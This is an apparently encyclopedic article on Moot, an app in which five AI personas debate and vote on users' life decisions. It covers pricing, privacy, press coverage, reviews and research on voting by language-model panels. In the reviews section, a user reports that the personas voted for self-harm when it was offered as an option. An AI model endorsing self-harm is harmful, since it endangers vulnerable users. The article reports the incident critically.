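# Moot: an app in which five AI personas vote on users' life decisions

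## What Moot does, who sells it and what it costs

Moot is an app for iPhones, iPads and Android phones in which five AI characters debate a question about the user's life and then vote on it. It became known in June 2026 through The Next Web's news article *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, which used it as a commercial example of people adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny. Most of the public information about how it works comes from the descriptions that its developer, Studio 42, wrote for Apple's App Store and Google Play.

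### From question to vote

A user starts a session by typing in a question, such as whether to leave a job. Moot then displays a debate among five advisers, which Studio 42 calls the Council: The General, The Sage, The Skeptic, The Diplomat and The Architect. Studio 42 promises in the app's March 2026 App Store listing that the five will examine the dilemma from different viewpoints, challenge one another and combine ideas. Each adviser then casts a vote, and the user sees a result, which The Next Web describes as a recommendation. This panel vote is the main visible difference between Moot and an ordinary chatbot, which would normally give a single answer.

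Studio 42 does not describe each adviser in the listing, so users can only guess from the names that The General will press for action and The Diplomat for compromise.

The five personas cannot tie on a yes-or-no question, but with three options they can tie by splitting two, two and one. Studio 42 also sells an extra council seat, which would presumably bring the panel to six and allow a three-three split. The listing contains no rule for breaking a tie.

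### One language model, several characters

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to a prompt (the written input it receives). It uses the prompt and the reply so far to estimate which word or word fragment is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training in conversation and a chat window.

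The model's reply depends on the whole prompt, including any part the user never sees. A developer can therefore put an instruction before the user's question, such as "Answer as a skeptic who looks for hidden costs, in no more than four sentences." The character in such an instruction is called a persona. The developer can give the same model a different persona by changing the instruction.

A five-way debate needs only some bookkeeping on top of this. An app could send the question to the model five times, each time with a different persona's instruction, to collect five opening statements. It could then give each persona the other four statements and request a reply, then ask it to choose between the options. Ordinary software would count the votes. With one opening, one reply and one vote per persona, that comes to fifteen requests. A cheaper design, which could look identical on screen,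 would use a single request for a complete script containing all five parts and the votes.

It is not clear from the listings which of these Moot uses. Studio 42 does not name the underlying model there or say whether there is more than one. It also does not explain how an adviser's vote is produced, or whether the vote has to agree with what that adviser just argued. In a review included in the June 2026 copy of the App Store listing, one customer guessed that Moot simply divides ChatGPT's output among the five advisers. Studio 42 replied to the review but did not address the guess.

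Two details suggest that the text comes from a remote server and not from the phone. The download is about 180 megabytes, which is very small for a language model that could sustain this kind of debate. Studio 42 also wrote, in reply to a complaint about the price, that it is "extremely costly for us to run the service".

Persona instructions can change a model's conclusions as well as its tone. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), Liu, Song and colleagues had AI agents debate 131 relationship dilemmas. They varied each agent's age, gender, country, social class, ideology and personality, and found that these traits affected both the agents' initial moral stances and the outcomes of the debates. Moot's advisers could therefore reach different conclusions. This is an inference, because a label such as The Architect is less specific than six defined traits, and much would depend on how Studio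 42 wrote the instruction behind each name.

Some other builders of AI panels have published more about their methods. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, released the code for a "council" described in Language Log's *LLM Council*. His program sends a question to several models from different companies, has them review and rank one another's answers, and has a "chairman" model write the final response. Those models can disagree because they were trained separately. If Moot runs on a single model, its personas can disagree only because of their instructions and any random variation in the replies.

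The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* presents ADEPT, an AI ethics panel for users such as hospital boards and policy teams. ADEPT logs every prompt, rebuttal and vote so that anyone can replay the debate. Replacing just two of its personas changed the arguments and alliances, even when the final policy choice stayed the same. Studio 42 sells additional advisers for Moot, so a customer who changes the panel may well change the debate too. The listing does not describe the instructions that would explain how.

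### The uses and promises in the listing

Studio 42 recommends Moot for decisions about careers, relationships, starting a business, handling conflict, improving habits and ethical or moral dilemmas, and for any situation in which the user feels stuck or unsure. Many of these are personal decisions, where the best answer depends partly on what the user values. An outsider can check a business plan for missing costs, but it is much harder to judge from a typed question whether the user would rather have the business than free evenings.

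Studio 42 calls the personas "expert", without saying what their expertise consists of, and compares a session to asking five mentors for help. A human mentor usually has some experience of the field and knows the person a little, but the listing mentions no source of knowledge about the user apart from the question.

The benefits in the listing include understanding hidden risks, seeing missed opportunities, balancing logic with emotion and "Stop second-guessing yourself". Elsewhere, Studio 42 promises users "decisions you can trust". Somebody who has just discovered a hidden risk has good reason to think again, and a product that ends second-guessing might stop them before the risk has affected their decision. Studio 42 may mean only fruitless worry, in which a person goes over the same considerations for weeks without learning anything new, but the listing does not distinguish this from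 useful second thoughts.

Studio 42 cites no study, user survey or follow-up of decisions to support these claims. The Next Web noted that the claims about the app's effectiveness come from the company and that nobody has evaluated them independently. The description contains no warning that the advice may be wrong, though the app itself may show one. Its terms-of-use link leads to Apple's standard app licence, not terms written for Moot.

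Moot has competitors. The maker of *AI Chooser & Decision Arbiter*, an App Store app, also advertises AI advisers for people who feel stuck, with examples ranging from choosing what to eat or wear to planning the next move in life.

### The company behind it

The App Store lists Studio 42 as the developer and Thoughty2 Ltd as the seller. Studio 42 appears to be a trading name for the company's apps, although the listing does not state how the two are related. According to Endole, a commercial database of British companies, Thoughty2 Ltd is a private company in Preston, Lancashire, incorporated in July 2015. Arran Joseph Lomas is its only director and the only person on record as controlling it.

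Thoughty2 is also the name of a related YouTube channel. *Lomas, Arran*, an entry in the international library catalogue VIAF, identifies Arran Lomas as the English YouTuber Thoughty2. The author's note on the bookseller World of Books' page for *Stick a Flag in It*, his popular history of Britain, names him as the channel's creator. The channel posts factual videos on odd and little-known subjects and had 5.69 million subscribers in July 2026, according to CreatorDB's *Thoughty2*.

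Moot comes from a small media business. Endole lists the company as having three employees and net assets of about £1.28 million for the financial year to January 2025, which ended before the app came out. A company of that size could not plausibly train its own leading language model. Moot much more likely uses someone else's, either one the company pays for by use or one that anyone can download.

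### Prices

The App Store marks Moot as free, but the free part is the download. A user needs the Moot Pro subscription to start a debate. There is a free trial, and one reviewer objected to having to enter payment details before it began. The March 2026 listing contained these purchases:

| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| Moot Pro Monthly | $9.99 |
| Moot Pro Yearly | $39.99 |
| Moot Pro (no period given) | $49.99 |
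| Moot Max (no period given) | $19.99 |
| Moot Max (no period given) | $99.99 |
| Council Seat Expansion | $4.99 |
| The Stoic, The Maverick, The Oracle and The Merchant (extra advisers) | $2.99 each |

Paying monthly for Pro comes to $119.88 a year, three times the yearly price. The larger Max price is evidently annual, since a customer complained in a review about paying $99 a year for "the big plan". That would make $19.99 the monthly rate. It is unclear from the listing what Max adds to Pro, or why there is an unlabelled Pro purchase at $49.99. Subscriptions renew automatically unless the user cancels at least 24 hours before the period ends.

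The business appears to be small. The app-tracking site AppGoblin estimated on its page *Moot* that in April 2026 the iPhone version had about 12,300 installs, 1,900 monthly active users and monthly revenue below $10,000. For the Android version, it estimated about 1,600 installs and 200 monthly users in March. These estimates are not company accounts, but they suggest that Moot is far smaller than the big chatbots, which people also use for advice about their lives.

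### Age rating and privacy label

In March 2026 the App Store rated Moot 16+, citing user-generated content and infrequent profanity or crude humour, suggestive themes, frightening themes and references to alcohol, tobacco or drugs. In June, a French-language discount site's page for the app, *Moot - Debate Anything*, showed 17+. Apple replaced the 17+ category when it revised its age ratings in 2025, so the June rating probably reflects the old scale rather than a stricter judgment of the app.

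The privacy label is a standard summary on each App Store page, and the developer supplies the information in it. Studio 42 sorted Moot's possible uses of data under three headings:

- Data used to track the user across other companies' apps and websites: identifiers, a category that covers such things as an account or device number.
- Data linked to the user's identity: contact information and identifiers.
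- Data that Moot may collect without linking it to identity: user content, identifiers, usage data and diagnostics.

The questions that people type presumably fall under user content, which Studio 42 says Moot may collect but does not tie to a named person. That assurance is weaker for Moot than it would be for a game, because the details of a question about whether to leave a particular husband or report a particular manager can identify people even without a name or account number. If Moot uses another company's model, that company's servers would also have to receive the question to answer it. The label has no entry that would identify such a company. Studio 42 links to a separate privacy policy for further detail.

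### Release and renaming

The Next Web wrote in June 2026 that Moot had launched "earlier this year", but the app tracker AppGoblin lists a December 2025 release for both the iPhone and Android versions. AppGoblin's date is the better evidence because it is specific and the same for both stores. The two accounts differ by only weeks or months.

The app was first called "Moot: AI Decision Maker". It still had that name in March 2026, both in the App Store and in AppGoblin's entry for the Android version. By April AppGoblin listed the iPhone version as "Moot - Debate Anything", with a store update dated 7 April. The new name emphasises debate rather than decisions, and would also suit a user who wants to hear a debate about history or football. In June the discount site's copy still began by calling Moot an "AI Decision Maker", with the same list of life decisions and the same promise to end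 second-guessing. Studio 42 gave no reason for the change in the listing.

Moot was still on sale in June 2026. Copies of the listing from that month show versions 1.4.3 and 1.4.4, both with only bug fixes announced. No later sign of a redesign or withdrawal has been found.

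## How the press and users received Moot

Press coverage of Moot consists mainly of one news article by Ana Maria Constantin, published in The Next Web on 20 June 2026, about six months after the app's release. Most of the article is about cognitive surrender, a term that the Wharton researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave coined for adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny. Moot appears in the subheading and the opening summary, but only two of the fifteen paragraphs are about it. Users have left a few hundred star ratings and a handful of written reviews, and every written review contains complaints.

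### The Next Web's article

Constantin first describes people who ask chatbots what to do about their jobs and relationships, then introduces Moot as a commercial product "built on this exact impulse". In the opening summary, The Next Web says apps like Moot are "monetising the instinct to outsource decisions".

The article names the five personas, mentions the debate and the vote, and describes the intended users as people who feel stuck on everyday choices. All of this appears in the two store listings, which Constantin cites. The article includes no interview with Studio 42 or anyone who has used Moot, and it doesn't describe a session in the app. Constantin warns that nobody has independently evaluated the company's claims.

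The store listing partly supports Constantin's description. In March 2026 Moot's App Store tagline was "End overthinking. Get clarity.", which offers relief from thinking about a decision. But Studio 42 also promises to help users explore their options from every angle, which they could do before making up their own minds. The article shows that the company markets Moot to people who want help deciding, but Constantin offers no evidence that those people adopt the panel's recommendation with little scrutiny.

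Constantin also argues that cognitive surrender is more a problem of design than of willpower. She writes that it is a predictable result when companies make AI tools as agreeable and effortless as possible. Moot only partly fits this description. It reduces a hard question to a quick recommendation, but its main selling point is that its advisers disagree. Constantin does not discuss whether watching them argue might make users more careful.

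### What came from Business Insider

Constantin took some of her material from a Business Insider report about people who consult chatbots. The Next Web credits that report for two examples of users and comments by Cornelia C. Walther, a senior fellow at Wharton's AI and Analytics Initiative. One user consulted Anthropic's Claude and the other an unnamed chatbot, so neither example involves Moot.

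It is unclear whether Business Insider mentioned Moot. Constantin gives no title or date for the report and does not attribute any information about the app to it. Since she cites the store listings for what Moot does, the most likely explanation is that she added the app to the story herself.

Walther criticized chatbots in general for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The comments come immediately after the description of Moot, so a reader could mistake them for criticism of the app itself. Walther argued that when a chatbot validates every instinct, the user loses the feedback that would normally prompt them to reconsider. This may apply less to a panel whose members take different sides, although five personas could all accept a user's one-sided account of a quarrel and disagree only about what to do next.

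### Later coverage

The later coverage added nothing about the app. Centennial Man's blog post *What does it cost to think?* (2026) reproduced Constantin's article on the day it appeared, with a link to the original. The Executive Brief's *Wharton researchers name “cognitive surrender”*, published on a business news site, retold the research story but left Moot out. It warned executives that responsibility can become unclear when staff accept a chatbot's answer and a manager later asks who made the decision.

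No journalist seems to have published a review based on using Moot. The article and its copies therefore amount to a single report, which relies on the developer's own description.

### Star ratings

Moot's ratings are fairly good on the iPhone and mediocre on Android. In the table below, the March iPhone figure comes from Apple's US listing and the others come from the app tracker AppGoblin.

| Date | Version | Average out of 5 | Number of ratings |
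|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | iPhone | 1.65 | 19 |
| March 2026 | iPhone, US App Store | 4.3 | 94 |
| March 2026 | Android, Google Play | 3.55 | 52 |
| April 2026 | iPhone | 4.31 | 246 |
| 11 May 2026 | iPhone | 4.31 | 258 |

The December average of 1.65, from 19 ratings, is poor evidence that early customers disliked the app. AppGoblin also gives a one-star share of 16.7% for the start of the same period, which would make the average at least 1.83 even if every other rating were two stars. At least one of these figures is wrong or covers a different set of ratings. The first row suggests a dramatic recovery, with the next 239 ratings averaging about 4.5, but that calculation depends on the 1.65 average being right.

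AppGoblin's breakdown by stars is also incomplete, covering only 70 of the 258 ratings in May. Of those 70, 52 are five-star, ten are one-star and eight are in between. Their average is 4.24, close to the overall figure. If they are typical, most people who rated Moot were very pleased and a sizeable minority were very displeased.

The lower Android average, 3.55 on AppGoblin's Google Play page, is based on so few ratings that ten more five-star ratings would have raised it to about 3.8. It is still a useful check on the iPhone figure, since Studio 42 used almost the same description in both stores.

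Moot's star ratings can be poor evidence of the quality of its advice, because they record how users felt at the time. Someone who asks whether to leave a job can give the app five stars within minutes, long before finding out whether leaving was a good idea. Some of the one-star ratings may come from people who reached the payment screen and never saw a debate, since Moot requires a subscription to start one.

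### Why the install figure is weak evidence

AppGoblin listed 12,900 installs of the iPhone version on 11 May, exactly 50 times the number of ratings. Its other iPhone figures for Moot show the same ratio, as do those for three unrelated iPhone apps: a party game (on the page *The Great Debate*), a developers' tool (*AppBook*) and Apple's own shopping app (*Apple Store*). The install figure is therefore probably not a separate measure of Moot's popularity.

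| App | Ratings | Listed installs | Installs per rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moot, iPhone, 29 December | 19 | 950 | 50 |
| Moot, iPhone, April | 246 | 12,300 | 50 |
| Moot, iPhone, 11 May | 258 | 12,900 | 50 |
| The Great Debate | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| AppBook | 18 | 900 | 50 |
| Apple Store | 553,100 | 27.65 million | 50 |
| Moot, Android, March | 52 | 1,600 | about 31 |

AppGoblin evidently estimates downloads by multiplying the number of ratings by 50, since real download counts would not be exactly 50 times the ratings for both an obscure party game and one of Apple's own apps. The estimate is accurate only if one user in fifty leaves a rating.

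The tracker's documentation, AppGoblin's *Free App Data Exports for Researchers & Data Scientists*, defines the install total as the count "as reported by the store". That cannot be right for iPhone apps, because Apple does not publish download numbers, according to AppTweak, which sells its own estimates.

The true number of installs could be very different. If one Moot user in 20 leaves a rating, 258 ratings would mean about 5,200 installs, but if only one in 200 does, they would mean about 51,600. The figure of 12,900 therefore adds no information beyond the ratings, and the estimate of 1,800 monthly active users may depend on that figure. The Android figure does not follow the 50-to-1 rule, so AppGoblin must have obtained it another way, and it may be more reliable.

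### The written reviews

The June 2026 copy of the App Store listing includes four written reviews, and Studio 42 replied to three of them. The reviews are much harsher than the average rating, possibly because disappointed customers are more willing to write reviews than satisfied ones. Four self-selected reviewers are not a fair sample of Moot's customers, so their reviews cannot show how often a fault occurs. They can still show that a fault exists, especially when the developer confirms it.

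Two of the four reviewers complained that the personas sound alike. One wrote that the advisers have no personality of their own and read like ChatGPT told to respond in a certain way. The other found the perspectives "repetitive and fairly generic" and did not feel they led to clearer decisions. Studio 42 accepted the criticism both times and promised to make the personas more distinct. This is a serious weakness because the app's listing promises "completely different viewpoints".

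The first of these reviewers also reported that personas "regularly vote against the outcome" they had supported in the debate. Studio 42 replied that it needed to "fix the voting inconsistency issue", and did not argue that the personas might have been persuaded by one another. Its reply makes this the best-supported of the complaints. While the fault lasted, a user who read the arguments could come away with different advice from one who looked only at the result.

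A third reviewer wrote that the votes always came out 3 to 2. The reviewer did not say how many questions they had tried, and Studio 42 did not respond to the point. If the pattern is real, a narrow result may be a poor measure of how difficult the question was.

Price came up repeatedly. The same reviewer thought $40 a year should buy everything and objected to paying $30 a month for extra chatbots. No single purchase in the March listing costs $30 a month, but monthly Pro and monthly Max together cost $29.98. Another customer called the $99 annual plan "atrocious" and offered $50. Studio 42 replied only to the first reviewer, admitting the price was "quite a premium" and saying it hoped to lower its costs.

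The reviewer who found the perspectives generic also disliked having to enter full payment details before the free trial, because this made it hard to judge the app without committing to it. Studio 42 thanked the reviewer but did not promise a change.

It is hard to tell how many of these problems remain, because the reviews in the copied listing are undated and its release notes cover only bug fixes.

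All four reviewers liked the idea of the app, including the two who were most disappointed with the results. The most positive review, titled "AMAZING APP, RIDICULOUS PRICE TAG", came from someone who often holds debates in their head and found that Moot helped with them. They also enjoyed choosing the panel's members on the paid plan and liked the range of extra personalities. The reviewer seems to have used the app to support their own thinking, although the review is too short to show whether they or the panel made the final decisions.

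One critical reviewer recommended going back to ChatGPT as a "personal diary/digital confidant". For users like this one, the useful comparison is between a panel of AI personas and a single chatbot. None of the four reviewers describes a specific decision made with Moot or its outcome.

### A report of an unsafe vote

The most serious complaint in the App Store reviews concerns self-harm. The reviewer who had noticed the 3-to-2 votes wrote that people had given the panel self-harm as an option, and that the personas had voted for it. The reviewer called for safeguards.

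This is one uncorroborated report. Its wording suggests that people other than the reviewer asked the question, and the reviewer does not explain how they learned the result. The other option was a trivial everyday task, so the question may have been a joke or a test of the app's limits. That would not excuse the vote, because an app cannot reliably distinguish a joke from a real crisis based on a single question. The safe response would be to hold no vote and direct the user to people who can help. This matters particularly for Moot because Studio 42 recommends it for any situation in which someone feels stuck.

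Studio 42 replied that it was working hard to ensure that "misuse has no place on the app" and was releasing frequent updates to deal with this and other issues. It neither confirmed nor disputed the incident, and it did not explain what the safeguards are or whether the panel can refuse to vote.

The same reviewer also asked for guard rails to stop people using Moot as a "crutch". Constantin raised a similar worry about dependence in The Next Web, but this reviewer had used the app. Studio 42 did not respond to the request for guard rails.

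## What a vote among five AI personas is worth

In the App Store, Studio 42 advertises Moot's debate as "far more powerful" than a single AI answer. Five personas could improve on one if their majority were right more often or if they raised points that a single answer would leave out. The research supports the second benefit more than the first, but neither makes the final count a good guide to a personal decision.

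### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right more often than not, and the votes are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the original version also assumes that all voters are equally competent and do not influence one another.

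If five independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. That is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (34.6%), exactly four are right (25.9%) and all five are right (7.8%). The majority of 101 such voters would be right about 98% of the time.

A panel is more accurate than one voter only because its voters make different mistakes. If four of the five copy the first, the panel is right 60% of the time, the same as one voter. If they copy the first in half of all cases and vote independently in the rest, the panel's accuracy is halfway between 60% and that of five independent voters.

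| Five voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each right 60% of the time, independent | 68.3% |
| Each right 60% of the time, copies in half of cases | 64.1% |
| Each right 60% of the time, always copies | 60.0% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independent | 31.7% |

In the last row, voters are wrong more often than right, as can happen when a question has a tempting wrong answer. The theorem then works in reverse, and the majority is wrong more often than a single voter.

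### How far the personas are independent

Moot's personas are unlikely to be independent. All five rely on the same account from the user, so a one-sided account can mislead them all in the same way. They also vote after a debate, so each vote can depend on what the others argued. They may all run on the same language model, too.

Using a different model for each persona would help less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and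 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Switching to better models would therefore not necessarily make Moot's personas more independent.

Shared errors can cancel out the benefit of voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong option, which often won the vote.

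Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is really worth. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 items from each of three collections, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer and used this formula:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always err together. On the first collection r was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On the other two collections the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A user may not know in advance which model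 is best, so a panel can still be safer than a model chosen arbitrarily.

The experiment closest to Moot is in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026). Three personas, a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat. Across 1,950 examples, they judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, read one another's arguments and then judged again. The skeptic added the most variety. Its errors had a correlation of 0.52 with the advocate's and 0.65 with the expert's, while the correlation between the advocate's and the expert's errors was 0.86. On two of the six datasets, the correlation between the skeptic's and the advocate's errors was below 0.4.

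Other results suggest that AIs built on the same model share more errors, but that using a different brand doesn't guarantee variety. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two AI judges trained from the same base model, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), adding a checker from another model family did not reduce shared errors, but pairing a hesitant model with a more decisive one did help. Moot's personas might benefit similarly if their instructions make them actually differ in temperament.

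The next table applies these correlations to a panel of five, using the average of the three figures, 0.67, for Ji's personas. The last column assumes each voter is right 60% of the time and treats the correlation as the share of cases in which all five copy one another.

| Type of voter | Error correlation | Five votes are worth | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 5.0 votes | 68.3% |
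| Different models, average pair of judges | 0.24 | 2.6 votes | 66.3% |
| Different models, Kohli's first collection | 0.39 | 2.0 votes | 65.0% |
| Personas on one model | 0.67 | 1.4 votes | 62.7% |

Nobody has published error correlations for Moot, so applying the table to the app is an inference. If its personas resemble Ji's, a majority vote of all five would be less than three points more accurate than one persona alone.

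Adding more personas on the same model would not solve the problem. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that repeated votes from one model settle on the answer the model gives most often. A larger panel therefore makes that answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct.

### What debate and personas do to accuracy

Debate might still make the panel useful if one persona could persuade the others with a good argument. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this with five agents on seven sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to medicine. The table gives average accuracy for two small models, using the best-performing form of debate for each.

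| Model | One agent | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Debate beat a single agent, but a simple vote on the agents' first answers did better still. Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent has a degree of belief in every possible answer and gives more weight to an answer each time another agent chooses it. Agents therefore tend to move towards the majority's answer, whether or not it is correct. On average, the moves towards and away from the correct answer cancel out, so the expected belief in it is the same after the debate as before, a property that makes the process a martingale. The proof assumes that agents count answers rather than weigh arguments, so an unusually good argument could still make a difference.

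The same researchers also tested panels of personas. On school mathematics problems, a panel that included a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 93.7% by voting and at most 89.0% after debating. On medical questions, a panel that included a doctor and a psychologist did slightly better after debating (up to 84.2%) than by voting (82.4%).

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, separated the effect of personas from the effect of simply asking more times. They ran 23 small models in debates with three agents and three rounds, which produces nine replies. For comparison, they also took a majority vote among nine separate answers from the same model. These are the averages over four kinds of task:

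| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 80.4% |
| Debate with personas | 81.9% |
| Debate without personas | 84.4% |
| Vote among nine separate answers | 84.8% |

The persona debate scored 1.5 points higher than a single answer, but a debate without personas scored another 2.5 points higher. Near-identical personas lowered scores the most, by four to seven points on three of the tasks compared with a debate without personas. This is a bad sign for Moot, since two of its reviewers complained that the advisers sounded alike. The loss may be smaller in the app, because Ferreira and colleagues used small models and some extravagant characters, including a Zen master who speaks in koans.

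Research on individual personas is mixed. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert roles lowered scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions but improved some writing and reasoning tasks. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in a persona's description could lower accuracy by almost 30 points.

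There is also evidence in favour of persona panels. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), debates became more accurate when identical agents received different personas, and more accurate still when the agents ran on different models. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues had 31 personas decide which of two stories was more like a third. Voting raised accuracy from 69.1% for a typical persona to 74.3% on one model, and by about three to four points on two others. Some of this gain may have come from asking each model 31 times rather than from the differences between personas.

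In that study, personas with a method of interpretation, such as a literary critic, were slightly less accurate individually than everyday characters such as a taxi driver. But their errors were less correlated (0.39 against 0.46), and their majority vote was slightly more accurate. An adviser with its own way of judging a question therefore seems to add more to a vote than one with only its own tone of voice.

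For questions with a correct answer, several replies are usually somewhat better than one. Much of that benefit comes from repetition, which a user could also get by asking an ordinary chatbot the same question in several separate chats.

### The best case for personas

The stronger argument for Moot is that its advisers may mention things a single answer would omit. A single answer about leaving a job might discuss pay and prospects but leave out the pension or the effect on a partner. A persona that raises one of these points could be useful even if it loses the vote.

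*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested this kind of variety on 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users, on subjects such as social norms and religion. A single sentence giving a model an occupation widened the range of opinions in all seven models tested. Telling a model to consider diverse perspectives had a negligible effect. Personality descriptions, such as "analytical and cautious", produced about 37% as much gain as occupations did. Among Moot's personas, The General and The Diplomat are occupations, while The Skeptic is closer to a personality.

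Detailed personas increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46% when each answered separately, but by only 15% when five of them talked together. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports a similar pattern for creative tasks, where debate improved the quality of ideas but made them less varied. In Ji's panel, the second round of arguments usually stayed close to the first. The opening statements may therefore be the most useful part of a Moot session, before the personas converge.

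Personas can also agree too readily on questions of value. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, had seven personas rank three options for child welfare or housing policy in 120 deliberations. Each persona had an assigned priority, such as security or a willingness to take risks. On child welfare, the concentration of first choices on one option was 70.9% when all the personas ran on one model and 46.1% when each ran on a different model. On housing, it was 46.0% and 22.9%. The models were small enough to run on a home computer, and a stronger model might follow the assigned priorities more closely. Still, Moot's advisers could agree because they share a model, even when their assigned priorities should lead them to disagree.

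### What a 3-to-2 result means

One reviewer wrote that Moot's votes always came out 3 to 2. A few such results in a row would prove little. If each persona voted by tossing a fair coin, there would be 32 equally likely combinations of votes, and 20 of them, or 62.5%, would split 3 to 2.

| Consecutive 3-to-2 results | Probability with five fair coins |
|---|---|
| 3 | 24% |
| 5 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.9% |
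| 20 | about 1 in 12,000 |

Fair coins also produce more close votes than independent voters with a shared preference. If each persona had an 80% chance of choosing the same option, only 25.6% of votes would split 3 to 2. Correlated errors make lopsided results even more common. In Kohli's first collection, all nine models were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Five personas on one model should therefore be unanimous fairly often, at least on easy questions.

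Twenty or more close votes in a row would suggest that the app's design produces the split. Studio 42 might instruct the model to keep the result close, or the model might write the whole debate as a script and tend to give it a dramatic ending. It might also be that three personas nearly always favour action and the other two caution.

A user could test the personas with questions that have obvious answers, such as whether to spend the rent money on lottery tickets. If two personas regularly vote for such plans, a 3-to-2 vote on a serious question should not count as evidence that the arguments are evenly balanced.

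### Why the theorem fits personal decisions badly

Condorcet's theorem would not apply to most of the questions Moot is meant for, even if the personas were reliable and independent. The theorem requires a correct option, and a personal decision may not have one that is independent of what the user values. In that case, it is unclear what it would mean for The Sage to be right 60% of the time. If the personas represent different priorities, their vote mainly reflects how many personas represent each priority.

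Suppose a user asks whether to leave a secure job and start a business. The invented votes below show how the count could work.

| Adviser | Main argument | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| The General | The opportunity may not last | Leave |
| The Architect | The user has a plan and a year's savings | Leave |
| The Sage | The user would regret never having tried | Leave |
| The Skeptic | The income forecast is too hopeful | Stay |
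| The Diplomat | The user's partner is worried about the risk | Stay |

The panel recommends leaving by 3 to 2. Suppose the user then replaces The General with The Stoic, one of the extra advisers on sale. The Stoic argues that the user could learn to be content in the present job and votes to stay. The panel now recommends staying by 3 to 2, although the savings, the forecast and the partner's worry haven't changed.

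A customer who dislikes the first result can thus change the panel and ask again, perhaps without noticing that they are choosing the answer along with the advisers. Equal votes are also a problem. If this user cares more about the partner's peace of mind than about everything else on the list, The Diplomat's argument should settle the question, but it counts for only one vote in five.

The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reports that the results of AI debates are sensitive to which personas take part and how their instructions describe them. In Ji's experiment, changing only the speaking order of the three personas shifted accuracy by up to eight points on one dataset, because the panel tended to move towards the verdict favoured by the first speaker's role.

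### A panel that kept its choice when its members changed

The Oxford ethics panel ADEPT provides some evidence on the other side. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, gave six personas a case in which 58 patients needed ventilators and a hospital system had only 32. All six ran on OpenAI's o3 model. They made opening statements, replied to one another and voted in secret on four possible rules.

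The first panel voted 4 to 2 for ranking patients by their chance of survival and breaking ties by lottery. Zohny then replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a legal adviser and a Kantian, who reasons from universal duties. The new panel chose the same rule, again by 4 to 2.

| Persona | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
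| Intensive-care nurse | Reassess and reallocate | Lottery for ties |
| Consequentialist | Reassess and reallocate | Lottery for ties |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery for ties | Never reallocate |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery for ties | Replaced |
| Care ethicist | Lottery for ties | Replaced |
| Legal adviser | Not on the panel | Lottery for ties |
| Kantian | Not on the panel | Never reallocate |

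So a change of members does not always change the outcome. The lottery had more votes than it needed. Even if the four continuing personas had all kept their original votes, it would have won the second debate with three votes, against two for reallocation and one for the rule against it. A 3-to-2 result in Moot has no such margin, since one changed vote would reverse it.

Although the total was stable, three of the four continuing personas changed their votes, and the debate shifted towards legal risk and duties to patients already on a ventilator. With only two debates, it is hard to know how much of this the new members caused, because o3's replies vary from run to run and the original panel might also have voted differently a second time.

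Zohny also points out that o3 may lean towards options that seem fair and uncontroversial. If so, both panels could have chosen the lottery because they shared a model, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the lottery was the best rule. Similarly, a Moot user who gets the same recommendation from several line-ups would have only weak evidence that it is the best choice.

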